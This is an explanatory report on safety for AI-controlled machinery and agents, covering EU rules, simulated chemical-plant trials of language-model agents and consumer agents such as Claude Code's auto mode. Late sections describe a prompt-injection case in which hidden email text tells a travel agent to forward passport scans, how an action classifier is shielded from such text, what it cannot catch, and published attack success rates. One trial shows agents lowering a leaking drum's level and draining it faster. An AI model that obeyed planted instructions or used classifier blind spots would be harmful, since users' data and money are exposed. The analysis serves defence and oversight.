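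Humanoid robots pose a deeper problem because a two-legged robot needs power to balance. Cutting the power to the gearbox arm is a safe response to almost any fault, since its brakes hold it still. An emergency stop that cuts the power to a humanoid may make it fall and injure someone. A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor releases about 530 joules if it topples over, roughly the energy of the same robot moving at 4 m/s. If it is 1.7 m tall, it can hit someone 1.7 m away. The separation formula doesn't account for this fall because it assumes that the danger ends when the robot stops.

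One solution is for the robot to kneel or sit before it switches off. But its balance software must then keep working during the emergency, which makes the software part of a safety function, and it needs the evidence that such a function requires. The backup on an uncrewed fighter has a similar problem.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for these machines to fill a gap left by existing standards. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industry. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. By June 2026 a committee was reviewing a first full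 draft. A parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

If the timetable holds, the standard will appear in mid-2028. It covers robots that move on legs, wheels or by other means and could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. This first part is for manufacturers, and ISO plans a second for integrators, so a factory that wants to put a humanoid on its gearbox line before then will have to build much of the safety argument itself.

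## European law on machines that learn

In the gearbox cell, a laser scanner and a separate safety controller protect the worker from the learned software. Suppose a company wants to sell a camera that replaces the scanner. A trained model finds people in the camera's images and stops the arm when someone comes too close, so the worker's safety depends directly on the model.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines and applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" AI in many sectors and originally covered the camera too. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed that by placing machinery mainly under the Machinery Regulation. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

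### Which products need an outside assessor

Most manufacturers assess their own machines, declare that they comply and attach the CE mark. For some riskier categories, the assessment involves a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to check products.

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists these categories in two parts. Part A products always need a notified body. Manufacturers of Part B products can assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal, and authorities presume that a product built to them meets the requirements those standards cover.

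| Product | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner that detects people | Part B | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover everything; otherwise a notified body |
| Camera sold separately, with "self-evolving" machine learning that ensures a safety function | Part A | A notified body |
| The same system built into a robot | Part A, for that system only | A notified body |
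| Robot arm with a learned planner that has no safety function | Not listed | The manufacturer |

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that a model with settings fixed before sale may still count as self-evolving if its training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells certification, so it benefits from a broad reading. The regulation mentions a "learning phase" and the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which suggests changes during use. But Part A is for products with serious potential risks where, for example, standards are missing or risk assessment methods are uncertain, and a fixed model also fits that description.

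For now, the camera's manufacturer probably needs a notified body on either reading of the definition. Even with a fixed model, the camera is a device for detecting people, which puts it in Part B at least, and existing harmonised standards do not fully cover AI. The definition will matter more once they do, because a manufacturer could then assess a camera with a fixed model without outside help.

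When the learning system is part of a larger machine, notified bodies assess only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). This keeps the assessment manageable, but a camera that detects everyone won't protect them if the integrator sets the stopping distance too short. The legal manufacturer of the whole machine has to catch that mistake.

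### Limits on learning after sale

The Machinery Regulation lets a machine learn in use, but the manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

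If the camera keeps stopping the arm because of reflections from a steel cabinet and learns to ignore them, it might also learn to ignore a worker in a reflective jacket. Since nobody can read the new rule from the model's settings, the manufacturer would struggle to show that the change is harmless. The safest way to comply is to freeze the detection model before sale and distribute improvements as tested updates.

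The rules are less clear when a customer changes the model. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the conformity assessment. A modification, which can be digital, is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. If a factory retrains the camera on its own pictures and makes it slightly worse at seeing people, the change might not meet that last condition. The factory would still have its duties as an employer, but it might not need a new conformity assessment.

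### What the machine has to record

The camera must be able to log interventions and every version of safety software uploaded after sale, and to keep each log for five years after the upload. If it counts as self-evolving, it must also record data about its safety-related decisions and keep that data for one year. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software is installed.

These logs would help an investigator find out whether an accident followed an update. But the decision data may be gone if a dispute begins more than a year after the accident. A record of what the model detected also may not show a person it missed, as with the kayak that the survey boat failed to detect.

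The regulation requires both logs only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so it gives an injured worker no direct right to see them. The restriction also protects workers, because an employer could otherwise use a safety camera's records to check how often they leave the bench.

### Stress and interaction with people

ISO 10218 sets no limits for stress, but the Machinery Regulation addresses it. Manufacturers must eliminate the operator's discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress or reduce them to the minimum possible. They should avoid a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The principle on monitoring would have ruled out much of what the US Army expected of Patriot crews. Protection against moving parts must also take account of the stress of sharing a space with the machine or interacting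 with it.

Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people appropriately, for instance with words or gestures, and tell operators what it is about to do and why. On the gearbox line, a light on the floor could show where the arm will move next.

These requirements are weak because the regulation gives no measure of stress, so a test house has no limit to test against. The manufacturer also can't control how many gearboxes an employer demands per hour.

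### What remains of the AI Act

Before the Omnibus, the camera would have had to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly. Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life, including tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 14 requires that the system be designed so people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

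These articles no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
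| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products it still covers directly; the new AI requirements for machinery |

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2027 for products, so the duties for the camera have been delayed by one year. The delay also means that the Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without the added AI requirements. If the Commission misses the 2028 deadline, the AI Act's own requirements will not cover machinery in the meantime, because the Omnibus has removed it from their scope.

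The Commission will have to adapt Article 14 with care. A person cannot approve each stop when the arm has a tenth of a second to react, and letting an operator easily override a stop is hazardous. Useful oversight would let a supervisor see when the lens is dirty or the model's confidence is low, and switch the cell to a slower mode. The Machinery Regulation already treats emergency stop devices as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

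The Omnibus also clarifies that AI used solely for performance or convenience is not a safety component under the AI Act, unless its failure would endanger someone. The gearbox arm's learned planner might therefore fall outside the high-risk category if a separate controller makes its failures harmless. That gives manufacturers a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep the safeguard separate from the learned part.

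### Military systems

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. Neither law would govern the radar-hunting drone described earlier, so a European army that wanted one would rely on national rules and the law of war.

The exclusions depend on a machine's design and use as well as the customer. The Machinery Regulation covers an ordinary robot arm that an army workshop buys to repair gearboxes, but not a special version that a manufacturer designs to load shells.

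### Standards that exist and standards that are late

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, in 2024. It classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect safety, and AI technology by how well existing safety standards apply to it. The camera makes safety decisions itself, so it belongs in the most demanding class of use. The report offers only guidance. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to supply requirements, but neither document is a harmonised standard, so following them does not by itself create a legal presumption that the camera complies.

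European standards cover AI less fully than most other machinery hazards. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records a review of about 670 existing standards and concerns that they only partly cover AI and cybersecurity. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, an account by a manufacturers' association, reports that the Commission wants to carry over the vast majority of them. That makes sense for standards on guards or brakes, but those standards don't help anyone decide whether a trained model recognises people well enough.

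Under the Omnibus, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. However, the AI Act standards were late, which was one of the EU's reasons for delaying the high-risk duties. The Commission's non-binding guide to the Machinery Regulation was due in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to IBF Solutions.

### What a notified body can check without a standard

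A notified body can assess the camera directly against the regulation's requirements. It can examine one design as a model for the series, inspect the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check a single unit. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must still base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

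Much of the work is familiar to assessors. They can calculate how often the electronics will fail, measure the time between a person's arrival and the stop signal, cover the lens, and try to install unauthorised software. They can also ask where the training pictures came from and test the model on people who are crouching, carrying boxes or partly hidden.

They can't look up how often the camera can acceptably miss a person. If the target were performance level d, the same as for the gearbox arm's other safety functions, and people approached the arm ten times an hour, the camera could miss no more than one approach in ten million. Under the 3/n rule, showing this would take 30 million independent approaches without a miss.

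No laboratory will run enough tests to prove the camera's failure rate, so assessors have to combine smaller tests with arguments about the design. Two competent bodies could reach different verdicts on the same camera, and a manufacturer could choose the more lenient one. A harmonised standard with a minimum set of tests would reduce that problem, even though passing them would not prove the failure rate.

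### Double regulation or a gap in protection

Manufacturers argued that two laws meant paying twice to show that one machine was safe. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the change and claimed that it saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. That figure is a maximum and comes from an industry lobby. Manufacturers might not have needed two assessors anyway, because notified bodies had agreed in 2025 that a machinery body could check the AI Act's requirements without becoming a full AI Act body.

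Even so, the complaint about duplication has merit. One risk assessment that covers both the arm's force and the camera's errors is probably better than two documents that each leave the interaction between these hazards to the other. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, presents the change as an attempt to avoid overlapping and inconsistent rules.

Unions and safety bodies worry about gaps and delay, especially in the rules on data quality, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, where the Machinery Regulation is less specific than the AI Act. Manufacturers must already correct or recall machines that do not comply, and warn authorities of any danger. But a manufacturer has to notice the problem first, and a camera that misses one person in a million may show no fault in any single factory. Moving the rules into one law was reasonable, but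 it would have been safer to keep the AI Act's duties in force until the replacements were ready.

### Whether workers have a say

Industry 5.0 is meant to involve workers closely in designing the technology they use, but the Machinery Regulation does not require manufacturers to consult them. Unions can comment when officials discuss the rules, but this does not give an assembly worker a chance to comment on the camera. European Commission minutes, for example, record that the European Trade Union Institute raised the issue of unclear seat-belt requirements.

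Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using any high-risk system at work. The Omnibus does not list this article among those the Commission must carry over to machinery, so workers beside the camera will not gain this limited right to be informed.

Older law gives workers more influence. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the safety consequences of new technology, including the choice of equipment. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, also have a right of co-determination over devices that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which could include the camera.

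Workers hold these rights against their employer, who usually buys a finished product. They can object to where the camera points or how fast the arm moves, but by then the manufacturer has chosen the training pictures and the notified body has finished its tests. An employer could involve workers earlier by running a trial before signing the contract and making the purchase depend on what they report.

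## Language-model agents in factories and plants

The safety camera in the gearbox cell only detects people. A language-model agent on the same site could read alarms, work orders and manuals, decide what is wrong and propose a change to a machine. It can injure people or ruin products through the equipment that carries out its commands.

The published evidence comes mostly from simulations and laboratory demonstrations. None of the experiments described below put an agent in charge of a working production line.

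### What the agents do

Operational technology consists of the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers arrange it in layers, with sensors and valves at the bottom, supervisory systems in the middle and business software at the top. In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It notes that companies typically use predictive machine learning in the lower layers and language models in the business layer, where the models may work on data exported from the plant.

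*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reviews several production jobs in which researchers have tried language models. One agent answers operators' questions and writes fragments of controller code. Others use a simulator to balance profit against environmental goals in a gas and oil separation plant. Another model sits above a production line's automation, reads a stream of events and produces scheduling or control commands.

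Some experiments go further and let agents issue the commands. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), agents run a simulated factory modelled on a small demonstration line, with modules that dispense, assemble, inspect and deliver parts. The simulated modules use a standard industrial interface, so engineers could replace them with real hardware. This helps development, but once real hardware is connected, a bad command that would have wasted a simulated part could move a real machine.

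*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) connected a language model to a real Siemens controller. A user typed requests in ordinary language, and the model changed up to four parameters. The test had 50 commands, 20 of which involved three or four parameters at once. The commands ran in sequence, so one mistake could spoil later commands, as it could during a real shift. The setup was a laboratory demonstrator with four example parameters, and it shows only that the connection works.

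### 500 trials on a simulated chemical plant

The most informative experiment is *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), from Imperial College London. *OperAItor* simulates a hypothetical plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Eight ordinary controllers keep temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets, or setpoints. Eleven independent interlocks override those controllers when a measurement reaches a dangerous value, and six of the interlocks stop the plant.

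The researchers ran 20 scenarios with injected faults such as failed pumps, leaks and a biased sensor. An agent could change a setpoint within a fixed range, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, request a few auxiliary operations or do nothing. It could not alter or bypass the interlocks. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking the agent's proposals. All five rejected malformed commands and setpoints outside the fixed range. One added no further check, another used a second call to the same language model to judge the proposal, and a third simulated the next 30 minutes. A fourth applied written rules about authority, evidence and procedure, and the fifth combined these rules with a simulation. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. In the first column, the agent could make a new decision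 every five minutes. In the others, only certain events, such as a new alarm, prompted a decision.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further check | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Rules only | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

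The agents clearly helped, but no check was best everywhere. The researchers ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. Among the larger differences, adding a judge that used the same model as the agent made results worse in two columns, probably because the judge misinterpreted the same things as the agent.

Rules helped the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the most. In four scenarios with a single failed pump, it did nothing when there was no further check, but started the spare within two and a half minutes when it had to satisfy the rules. Rules that only filter proposals could not have had this effect. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that having to complete a structured form helped the agent produce a usable command.

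The most worrying result came from a scenario in which a drum of condensed liquid was leaking. An agent with no further check lowered the drum's target level to a value within the permitted range, and the ordinary controller drained more liquid. An interlock stopped the plant about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes with no agent. In a follow-up test that gave agents more information about the process, two models still sometimes proposed changes that would have drained the drum faster.

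In four other scenarios the condenser lost most of its cooling, and no single permitted action the researchers tried kept the plant within safe limits. A useful agent must recognise such cases and call a person instead of trying one setting after another.

### What the trials leave out

Comparing the agents with no agent at all overstates their benefit. The simulated plant had no operator responding to the faults and no automatic rule for starting a spare pump, yet many of the recoveries consisted of starting one. A few lines of conventional code could do the same. CISA advises companies to check whether an established technology meets their needs before they choose AI, and a fair trial would include such a technology in the comparison.

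The simulation check was also unrealistically good, because it used an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its true current state. The interlocks read that true state as well, so a faulty sensor could not affect them. No one approved the agent's actions. The only person represented was a simulated shift operator who asked for interlocks to be reset after the faults ended.

The simulation paused while the agent was deciding, so slow decisions did not affect the plant. With Mistral 7B and the simulation check, the average decision took 405 seconds. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, an uncontrolled plant stopped after about 414 seconds, and detecting the same fault took up to two minutes in a separate test. A real plant would probably have stopped before the agent decided. GPT-5 nano with rules alone averaged 28 seconds, which would leave at most about four and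 a half minutes for an operator to approve the action and for the spare pump to take effect.

Vyas and colleagues tested a similar design on a smaller simulated plant, which mixes liquids from several tanks. One agent planned a recovery from each fault, another chose which valves and pumps to switch on, and a simulator and fixed rules checked the result. If the agents found no acceptable plan in time, a safety system took over. This design also had no human approval step.

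GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. Ten of each model's runs seem to have been fault-free, so GPT-4o-mini recovered from 41 of 50 faults. It always activated the pumps and valves it needed, so a test that checked only for required actions would have given it a perfect score. However, it sometimes switched on extra ones. When the main pump was wearing out, 71 of its 184 activations were unwanted, and asking it to try again fixed only 44% of the runs that needed correction.

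All these models are small, and stronger ones may make fewer mistakes. But a plant manager cannot tell from a lower error rate which mistakes remain, so the checks around the agent still matter.

### Raising an oven's temperature to clear a backlog

Suppose a factory cures painted metal parts in an oven at 180 °C. Each part spends 20 minutes inside, and the line finishes 60 parts an hour. New parts arrive at the same rate, so a backlog of 120 parts never shrinks. A supervisor tells the agent, "Raise the oven temperature to clear the backlog."

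The agent proposes 195 °C and 15 minutes, which would raise output to 80 parts an hour and clear the backlog in six hours. A simulation then tests the proposal and a separate agent validates the result, much as in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), but an operator must also approve the proposal.

A deterministic checker, which always gives the same answer to the same input, compares the proposal with written limits. The oven's permitted range is 170 to 200 °C, and the extraction fan must be running. A simulation then predicts whether the oven can reach 195 °C and whether the paint will cure in 15 minutes. The operator sees the proposal and approves it, and the ordinary controller adjusts the heaters. A separate safety system with its own temperature sensor cuts the heat at 230 °C.

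| Step | What it can catch | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checker | A request for 295 °C, or any increase while the fan is off | A permitted setting that is wrong for today's parts |
| Simulation | Heaters too weak to cure a full load in 15 minutes | Harm to anything the model leaves out |
| Operator approval | A problem the operator knows about or can see on the screen | A problem that neither the operator's experience nor the screen reveals |
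| Ordinary controller | Small drifts away from 195 °C | A wrong setting, which it holds accurately |
| Independent safety system | Runaway heating | Anything that goes wrong below 230 °C |

Suppose that today's parts have rubber seals that withstand only 185 °C. The checker accepts 195 °C because it checks only against the oven's limits. The simulation models heat and paint but not rubber. An experienced operator might remember the seals, but a newer one who sees only "195 °C, within limits, backlog cleared by 16:00" on the screen has no reason to object. The controller then holds the oven at 195 °C, which is too hot for the seals but far below the point at which the safety system would act. The seals harden and may leak months later.

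The best repair is to add the missing fact to the checker. The rules in Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment require an agent to cite evidence from a trusted record before some actions. The factory's checker could likewise reject any temperature change that does not cite the heat rating of the current batch. This protects only against hazards that someone has thought to write down. As Vyas and Mercangöz point out, such rules show only that an action complies with a policy, not that the policy is right.

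A check can also become outdated before the command is sent. If the checker accepts 195 °C at 9:00 for parts without seals, the batch may have changed by the time the operator approves it at 9:40. The system should therefore repeat the check immediately before it sends the command.

As with run-time assurance, the checker and the safety system would prevent a temperature of 295 °C whether the agent made an arithmetic mistake or followed a prompt injection in a supplier's document. However, even an independent safety system depends on working equipment. In the simulated chemical plant, an interlock could signal a vent to open fully while a fault held it at 20% open.

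### Three grants of autonomy

The factory could give the agent one of three levels of freedom:

| Grant | How the oven's setting changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The operator enters it by hand | The operator may copy a wrong setting |
| Operator-approved action | The agent's command goes through after approval | Approval may become routine |
| Closed-loop action within limits | The agent's command goes through once the automatic checks pass | A wrong but permitted setting reaches the oven without anyone seeing it |

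Limiting an agent to advice has a security advantage, because the agent needs to read data but not send commands. CISA recommends pushing data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An intruder who took over the agent could then mislead the operator but could not command the oven directly.

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose a similar ladder for finance, insurance and healthcare, from suggesting to planning, executing and delegating. Each higher step requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. This design rule is not an experimental finding, but it is sensible because each step removes a chance for a person to catch a mistake.

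The joint guidance advises caution about all but the first grant. CISA says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It also advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The chemical plant experiment was consistent with the first recommendation, since separate interlocks made the safety decisions, but its agents acted without a human in the loop.

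Other recommendations cover the steps before and after approval. Companies should test an AI system first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and finally in the plant. They should set thresholds below which the process reverts to conventional automation or manual control. Suppliers should disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and the plant's operator should be able to switch AI features off. Logs should record the agent under its own identity so that investigators can tell its commands from a person's.

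The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical limits, so it does not specify how many wrong oven settings are acceptable. It is still right to favour human approval for now, because the published evidence for closed-loop action comes from simulations. The factory could make an exception for thoroughly tested actions that are easy to reverse, such as returning the oven from 195 °C to its usual 180 °C. The exception should not cover the faster belt speed, because parts that spend only 15 minutes at 180 °C might come out uncured.

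### What surveys find missing

Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. They did not cover factories, but the four gaps they found in each field are relevant there too. Safety guarantees do not cover unfamiliar or hostile conditions, trustworthiness has no standard evaluation method, developers rarely combine formal verification with run-time monitoring, and human oversight is inadequate. The researchers suggest graded certification, like that in aviation and the car industry.

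Mirto and colleagues add that tests of separate components can miss failures caused by how the components interact. In the oven example, the checker, the simulation and the approval screen could each pass its own tests while a batch change between two steps ruined the parts. Evidence therefore has to cover whole runs, from the supervisor's request to the finished part. They constructed the industrial case study in their survey to illustrate the problem, so it cannot show how often such failures happen.

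Evidence from one plant also may not carry over to another. *ADMITBench* (2026) offers a common format for judging whether an agent's proposed action is admissible and demonstrates it in two profiles, but it has not yet established comparisons across plants and suppliers that developed their systems independently. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a dissertation, leaves combining simulation tests with formal checks to future work and suggests that run-time monitoring could also help.

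Even small changes can make results out of date. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that scores may differ in the newer version of their simulator, which changes a steam valve's range and some setpoint limits. A worn valve could change a real plant at least as much.

### Whether approval keeps the operator in charge

Supporters of human approval expect it to preserve the operator's authority and skill. CISA lists maintaining human training among its benefits, but also warns that reliance on AI can erode the manual skills needed when the AI fails. Which effect dominates depends on what the operator does before approving.

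If the agent sends 40 requests in each eight-hour shift, or one every 12 minutes, and one request in 200 is harmful, the operator will see a harmful request about once every five shifts. An operator who approves everything without looking will be right 99.5% of the time and will seem efficient until an approved request does harm. The Patriot crews showed what automation bias can lead to, and they had far less time to think than an oven operator does.

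Studies outside manufacturing describe the same danger. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, lists fatigue, misplaced trust, time pressure and unclear ownership among the ways approval can fail. It recommends showing the evidence and uncertainty behind each request and avoiding repeated requests that contain little information. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns of the same loss of skill that Hawley described in Patriot crews, and adds that agents let people oversee work they were never trained to do. In the factory, a production manager who understands deadlines but not rubber seals might approve oven settings.

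There is little direct evidence on how serious this is. The network survey found no study that focused mainly on how people work with an operational language-model agent over a long period, so nobody has properly measured the resulting bias, fatigue or loss of skill. The industrial experiments described here did not study operators approving an agent's actions over weeks or months either.

A factory could test whether operators catch the agent's mistakes by occasionally inserting a proposal known to be wrong, with a safeguard to stop it from reaching the oven, and counting how many operators reject it. Operators could also choose their own setting for some requests before they see the agent's, and run the oven by hand on some shifts. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. These measures take time, which reduces the savings that justified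 the agent, but without them the operator's authority may be only formal.

Operators also need to be able to reject proposals without being penalised. If the supervisor who wants the backlog cleared counts rejections as delays, the approval step will become a less effective check, even if every operator is skilled and alert.

Approval also protects only the person who gives it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional using the AI and neglects the people whom the decision affects. Here, the person most affected may be the worker unloading the oven, who would have to handle a third more parts an hour for six hours. The request could pass every technical check and gain the operator's approval without anyone asking that worker. A factory that takes Industry 5.0 seriously would limit the pace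 of work the agent can set, as well as the temperature, and agree the pace limit with the workers who unload the oven.

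## Consumer agents that act in a browser or on a computer

The factory's curing oven has a trained operator and a safety system that can cut the heat, but people who ask an agent to book a flight from their inbox usually have no such safeguards. They give the agent access to their accounts and money, and it reads pages and messages that strangers wrote. The US military also uses models from the same families, but with consumer products the user decides, mostly alone, how much the agent may do.

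### What the products allow by default

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for working with files and software, used to ask its user before it changed a file or ran a command. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks actions instead of the user. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, extending it to people who never write code.

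Other developers made different choices about when an agent should stop for the user. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked before sensitive steps, while Google's Gemini assistant carried out one set of actions and then waited for the next instruction. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, worked by itself once it had a task.

| | Claude Code in auto mode (2026) | ChatGPT Agent (end of 2025) | Comet (end of 2025) |
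|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | Edits inside the project folder, and whatever the classifier allows | Steps that do not count as sensitive | Everything, once it has started |
| Asks a person | After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, or where the user has set an "ask" rule | Before sensitive steps such as checkout | No approval step |
| Containment | An optional sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools | A virtual computer run by OpenAI, with limited network access | None documented |
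| Monitoring | The classifier, plus a scan of what the agent reads | A "watch mode" for critical actions | Defences against prompt injection |

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run themselves. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents of this type as working in a persistent workspace with files, a terminal, a browser, logs and permissions, and using "skills", which are reusable procedures for particular jobs. Whoever installs such an agent can rewrite its code and so remove its limits. This suits experts who want to inspect every safeguard, but it also means that no developer can stop a beginner who copies a permissive set-up from a video.

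Commercial products also give users considerable control over permission checks. In Claude Code, 62% of users have at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Auto mode ignores permissions broad enough to allow any command, but a user can leave the mode with a keystroke. The company that pays for a team's accounts can set the starting mode for everyone or disable auto mode.

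Logs and ways to undo actions are less consistently available. Of the 30 products in the index, 10 showed detailed records of each action. Staufer and colleagues found no usage monitoring beyond rate-limit notices for 12 products, and four had no documented way to stop the agent. Claude Code skips the classifier for edits inside the project folder partly because programmers can review those edits in their version history, a safeguard that sent emails lack.

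### From the inbox to the payment

Suppose a user types, "Book my flight to the Lisbon conference. The details are in my inbox. Spend at most €300." The table shows how a browser agent with the safeguards described above would handle this task.

| Step | What can stop a mistake | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to the mailbox and the travel site | The agent asks before logging in | Afterwards it can do whatever those accounts allow |
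| Read the inbox | A scanner flags text that looks like planted instructions | An ordinary-looking email with a false date |
| Choose a flight | The price limit; a user who is watching | The right price on the wrong day |
| Enter passport details | A classifier checks where the data is going | A fake booking site that looks plausible |
| Pay | The user's approval; the bank's own security check | A user who looks only at the price |
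| Afterwards | The log; the airline's cancellation terms | A ticket with no refund |

Checkout is the best place to involve a person, because one screen can show the passenger, date, route and price. A request to approve one click among fifty gives the user much less information. This fits Anthropic's data, in which Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Some plans will be rejected over taste rather than safety, but users are at least reading them.

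Unattended tasks weaken this protection. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scheduled runs on Anthropic's cloud normally start in auto mode, and the user does not choose the mode. If an action needs a person's answer, the question stays pending until somebody opens the session. A fare could expire in the meantime, but an unwanted purchase would be worse.

The airline may not know that it is dealing with an agent. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index to sign its web requests, which lets a site verify where they came from. Requests from six others looked like those of an ordinary Chrome browser, which would make it harder to tell later whether a person or an agent clicked "buy".

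### How prompt injection works

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text. Training teaches it to give the request more weight, but nothing in the software guarantees that it will. An attacker could add a line of white text to a hotel's confirmation email, telling travel assistants to forward the user's passport scan to a "verification" address. The user would not see the line, but the agent might obey it.

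Auto mode has two defences against this. A scanner checks incoming material and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. The classifier then checks the agent's proposed actions, but has access only to those actions and the user's messages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that hiding the email from the classifier stops planted text from influencing it, and that hiding the agent's explanations stops the agent from persuading it. However, the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. It could detect a passport scan going to an unfamiliar address, which should be enough to block the action. But if the agent made a booking for 14 May when the invitation says 15 May, the classifier couldn't detect the error.

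### What the published attack rates measure

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the versions available on 17 July 2026. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times and counted an attack as successful if it would have done irreversible harm, such as stealing data or committing fraud. The other results below come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and, for the older Opus 4.6, from VentureBeat.

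| Agent | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | Trajectory Labs, 720 attempts | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | The same | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | The same | 19.03% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards | Operating a screen, up to 200 attempts | 57.1% |

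The comparison with Codex warrants some caution because Anthropic paid for it and its own system did better. The attackers had tuned their attacks on an older Claude model, which could have helped or hurt the newer models' results. The test also left out the protections in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI updated its automatic review before Anthropic published the results. Even without safeguards, attacks on the newer Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models themselves and auto mode added little.

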